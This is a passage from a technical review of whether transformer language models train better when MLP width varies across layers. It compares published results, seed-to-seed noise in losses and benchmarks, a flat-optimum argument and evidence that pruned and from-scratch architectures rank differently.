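| *Crown, Frame, Reverse* | MLP width, heads | 180M | Middle-heavy, narrowly | 0.066 | 1 (baseline 5) | Weak: a 12-layer uniform model was 0.085 better |
| Ikeda and colleagues | MLPs removed or enlarged | 285M | MLPs in last 90% of layers | 0.036 (W) | 1 | Sound |
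| Ikeda and colleagues | MLPs removed or enlarged | 1.2B | MLPs in middle 70% | 0.011 (W) | 1 | Sound |
| Bayat and colleagues | MLP width, three blocks | 440M | Early-heavy | 0.02 | 1 | Sound |
| Bayat and colleagues | MLP width, cosine | 440M | Early-heavy | 0.12 | 1 | Sound |
| Bayat and colleagues | MLP width, cosine | 1.3B | Early-heavy | 0.013 (W) | 1 | Sound |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | MLP width | 440M | Measured, mostly early-heavy | 0.019 | 5, paired | Sound |
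| Wu and colleagues | Whole-layer width | 2B | Narrow-middle | 0.025 | 1 | Sound, but with a narrower stream |

Pruning results suggest that late layers can be smaller, which agrees with three of these studies. Tests on trained models are much worse at predicting which particular layers need capacity. Deleting the last layer's MLP from Llama-2-7B raised its loss by 0.49 nats, and linearizing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B raised its loss by 1.81 nats. Yet the 1.2-billion-parameter model of Ikeda and colleagues had no MLPs in its first six and last six layers, and it did about as well as its uniform baseline. The models differ, and this one had larger MLPs elsewhere to make up for the missing ones. But a model can evidently train well without MLPs in layers where deleting or linearizing one would badly damage a finished model.

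Nobody has tested Balogh's proposal directly. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they also narrowed attention, and their narrowest layer is three-quarters of the way up the network.

### Why the training studies disagree

Wu and colleagues suggest that the best profile changes when the whole layer varies instead of only the MLP. That might explain why their models widen again near the output while the tapered models do not, but it cannot explain why Ikeda and colleagues disagree with Bayat and colleagues, since both groups varied only MLPs.

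Those two groups do differ in whether they removed MLPs or only narrowed them. Bayat and colleagues suspect that removal muddies the comparison because it changes the model's effective depth. But if each added unit of width helps less than the one before, a layer that works well without an MLP should gain little from a wide one. Ikeda and colleagues' 12-layer model had no MLPs in its first four layers and still beat its baseline, while Bayat and colleagues found extra width most useful in that same early third. Both results can hold in the same model only if an MLP needs some minimum width before it becomes useful.

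Differences in depth might explain the conflicting results, because the evidence for late MLPs is strongest in the 12-layer models. But early MLPs did worst in the 40-layer reruns at 1.2 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' narrow-middle shape also beat uniform models at 16, 24, 32 and 40 layers, although model size and training length increased with depth.

A weak baseline probably explains why every unequal profile helped in *Crown, Frame, Reverse*, but it doesn't explain why two studies with sound baselines disagree about which end of the model should get more capacity.

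### How much do repeated runs differ?

Mudarisov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.022 nats between seeds, but most published figures are lower. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a small model with five seeds, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a larger model with five seeds on only 200 million tokens. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) gives losses for two seeds at each of two sizes, and *SPICE* (2026) quotes a four-seed study of distributed training. The table converts these results to standard deviations.

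| Source | Parameters | Runs | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50M | 5 | 0.003 |
| *SPICE* (quoted) | 134M | 4 | up to 0.011 |
| *Crown, Frame, Reverse* | 180M | 5 | 0.011 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 191M | 2 | 0.006 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300M | 5 | 0.008 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 374M | 2 | 0.004 |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | 440M | 5 | 0.022 |

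*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs throughout training instead of at the end. Its figures imply that two runs of a 124-million-parameter model differed in loss by 0.011 to 0.016 nats on average. The difference between runs also depends on the training settings. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs at 111 million parameters differed very little, except when the learning rate stayed at its highest value and the loss sometimes spiked.

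The difference between two single runs has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of either run. If each run's standard deviation is 0.006 to 0.011 nats, a gain must exceed roughly 0.017 to 0.031 nats to stand out at two standard deviations. The gains of 0.036 and 0.039 nats that Wu and colleagues found at 1 billion and 500 million parameters exceed this range. Their gains of 0.022 and 0.025 nats at the other two sizes are borderline. The gains of 0.011 nats from Ikeda and colleagues and 0.013 nats from Bayat and colleagues at the 1-billion scale fall below it, though the evidence for the tapered models comes from eight comparisons that nearly all went the same way.

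There is little evidence on noise between training runs above a billion parameters. With three seeds per model, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) ruled out a loss improvement of more than 0.003 nats from one optimizer change at 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters. If noise is generally that low in large models, the 0.025-nat gain at 2 billion parameters is unlikely to be luck. The same paper notes that repeating runs at this scale is uncommon.

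Sharing a seed between the two models removes only some of the noise. In three such pairs at 191 million parameters, *Loopback Transformer* found that its design changed the loss by −0.005, +0.001 and −0.006 nats, so a researcher with only the first pair would have reported a small gain.

Benchmark scores are noisier than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many tests varied greatly, while perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. Averaging over tests reduces the noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter run three times on different text. Scores on single tests varied by up to 1.7 points, but the average had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Repeating the whole run should produce more variation. In *Synthetic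 Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points. The 1.1-point gain of Wu and colleagues is about twice that range, while the tapered models' gains at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.10 to 0.35 points, are smaller than it.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among a run's last few checkpoints when repeating the run would take too much compute.

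Noise can therefore explain several of the small gains, but not the disagreement over whether early or late layers should get more capacity. In the three-block test of Bayat and colleagues, models with early-heavy and late-heavy MLPs finished with losses 0.08 nats apart. In the 12-layer models of Ikeda and colleagues, removing the first two MLPs and removing the last two gave losses 0.05 nats apart, in the opposite direction. Both gaps are several times the usual variation between runs.

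### Why many profiles give similar losses

Let $w^*$ be the best set of widths for a given total. A profile that differs from it by $\delta_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ must have $\sum_\ell \delta_\ell = 0$, because the total stays the same. To second order, its loss is

$$L(w^* + \delta) \approx L(w^*) + \sum_\ell \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_\ell}\,\delta_\ell + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell,m} H_{\ell m}\,\delta_\ell\,\delta_m,$$

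where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. At the best allocation every layer has the same marginal value $\mu$, so the middle term equals $-\mu\sum_\ell \delta_\ell$, which is zero. Only the squared term remains. A profile half as far from the optimum loses a quarter as much, and profiles close to the optimum are hard to tell apart.

In the loss formula of Mudarisov and colleagues, moving away from the best allocation can raise the loss only slightly. Suppose two layers have widths that add up to 2, and the first layer's function is four times as hard to approximate. With an exponent of 1, the part of the loss that depends on width is $4/w_1 + 1/w_2$.

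| Ratio of widths | Width-dependent loss |
|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 6.75 |
| 1 : 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 : 1 (best) | 4.50 |
| 3 : 1 | 4.67 |
| 4 : 1 | 5.00 |

Even with such different layers, the best widths reduce this part of the loss by only 10 percent. Any ratio between 1 : 1 and 4 : 1 beats equal widths, so two researchers could recommend quite different profiles and both be right that theirs helps. The curve through the three-block results of Bayat and colleagues implies that a taper half as strong as the best one would give a loss only 0.005 nats higher, a difference smaller than most estimates of the noise.

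A flat optimum therefore explains why several different profiles gain 0.01 to 0.03 nats. It also implies that uniform models already perform nearly as well as the best allocation, since the most any profile can gain is the uniform model's shortfall from the optimum.

### Results that a flat optimum does not explain

Near an optimum the loss surface has the shape of a bowl, so opposite changes to a uniform model $u$ cannot both help:

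$$L(u+\delta) + L(u-\delta) - 2L(u) \approx \sum_{\ell,m} H_{\ell m}\,\delta_\ell\,\delta_m \ge 0.$$

Yet in *Crown, Frame, Reverse*, the early-heavy and late-heavy models each beat the 18-layer uniform model by about 0.06 nats. The two allocations are opposites except in the last layer, which is large in both. Averaging their MLP widths layer by layer gives nearly uniform widths for the first 17 layers, with multipliers falling from 2.5 to 2.3, and then a multiplier of 4.0 in the last. If loss is a bowl-shaped function of the widths, a model with these average widths should do at least as well as the two models do on average. Enlarging only the last layer should therefore improve the uniform baseline by about 0.06 nats, give or take the effect of rounding attention heads. This indirectly supports the suspicion that the gains in that study came from the last layer rather than the profile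 of the others.

The 0.12-nat gain that Bayat and colleagues got from a cosine taper is harder to explain. Their perplexities at 440 million parameters are exponentials of losses rounded to two decimals, so rounding can change the difference between two losses by up to 0.01 nats. The table gives the losses from their full sweep, in which the uniform model's loss was 2.79. The sigmoid schedule reduces width steeply around the middle of the model, so most layers are close to one of two widths.

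| First and last MLP (times baseline) | Cosine | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 0.75 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| 1.375 and 0.625 | 2.68 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| 1.625 and 0.375 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| 1.75 and 0.25 | 2.74 | 2.79 | 2.84 |

The linear column looks like a flat optimum, with every model's loss within 0.04 nats of uniform. In the cosine column, all five models beat uniform by at least 0.05 nats, so one lucky run can't explain the result. But for the same endpoints, the cosine widths lie between the linear and sigmoid widths in nearly every layer. For the cosine loss to be about 0.1 nats below both, loss would have to change far more steeply with allocation there than anywhere else in the data, so an accidental difference in training seems more likely.

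*DeLighT* also doesn't fit, since its model with more capacity in later layers beat the reversed one by 0.05 nats. But its layers differ so much from ordinary transformer layers that the best allocation for them could be different.

### Layers adapt to the sizes they have

The failed forecasts have a common cause, which is co-adaptation. During training, each layer adjusts to what the other layers do and to how much capacity each layer has. A layer's score therefore describes its role in one trained model, and a layer at the same position may have a different role in a model with different widths.

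The scores change during training. According to *Crown, Frame, Reverse*, He and colleagues tracked the similarity scores of a 7-billion-parameter model over 500 billion tokens of training. The scores were fairly even across depth at first. Later, the layers at both ends and in a broad middle band came to matter most, although all the layers stayed the same size.

Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, give a formula that shows why one layer's value depends on the rest. They treat each layer's addition to the output as a prediction $u_i$ of the correct value $y$. With $\bar u$ for the average of $n$ predictions,

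$$(y - \bar u)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y - u_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\bar u - u_i)^2.$$

The error of the layers' average prediction is their average error minus their diversity. Suppose the correct value is 2 and two layers predict 1 and 3. Each is off by 1, but their average is exactly right, and deleting either layer makes the prediction off by 1 again. If both predict 3, deleting one changes nothing. The layer that predicts 3 looks essential in one model and useless in the other, though it does the same thing in both. Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that adding layers helps only when the layers behave differently.

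Changing the widths seems to change these roles. Wu and colleagues applied the output stage to the residual stream after each layer of their 2-billion-parameter models. Through many of the early and middle layers, the variable-width model gave the correct token a higher probability than the uniform model at the same depth. Its wide early layers apparently did work that a uniform model does later. Balogh expects something similar from a model with thin middle MLPs, since the model would never learn to rely on nonlinearity it doesn't have.

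An older result suggests that pruning can still find good architectures. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that structured pruning of image networks was useful mainly for the architecture it produced. Training that architecture from random weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning the pruned model.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made the same comparison with language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion tokens, cut it to about half its size with four structured pruning methods, and retrained the pruned models on 50 billion tokens. They also trained models with the same four shapes from random weights. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

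| Pruning method | Layers | Layer width | MLP width | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50B tokens | From scratch, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 32 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 32 | 3,456 | 7,552 | 8.63 | 11.28 | 8.85 |
| Minitron, width | 32 | 3,072 | 9,216 | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Minitron, depth | 16 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |

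The four shapes rank in exactly the opposite order after pruning as they do when trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, and the order changes again with 250 billion tokens. These are single runs, and the shapes differ in overall dimensions rather than in how capacity varies over depth. The pruned ranking is also hard to use for choosing a new model's shape, because it partly reflects how well each method preserved the original weights, which a new model doesn't inherit.

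Measurements on trained models may still have some value. Mudarisov and colleagues derived width profiles from a trained uniform model, and these profiles did slightly better than uniform widths, but they didn't come from a removal test. The group also measured how much the loss rose when they removed some of the rank from each MLP, but used that sensitivity only as a check. Gromov–Wasserstein work tracked the sensitivity more consistently than topological work did, yet the models based on the two measures finished only 0.003 nats apart.

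The method assumes that layers keep roughly the same roles after the widths change. Repeating the measurement on the model with the new widths would test this. If it led to a very different profile, the first measurement would have described only the uniform model.
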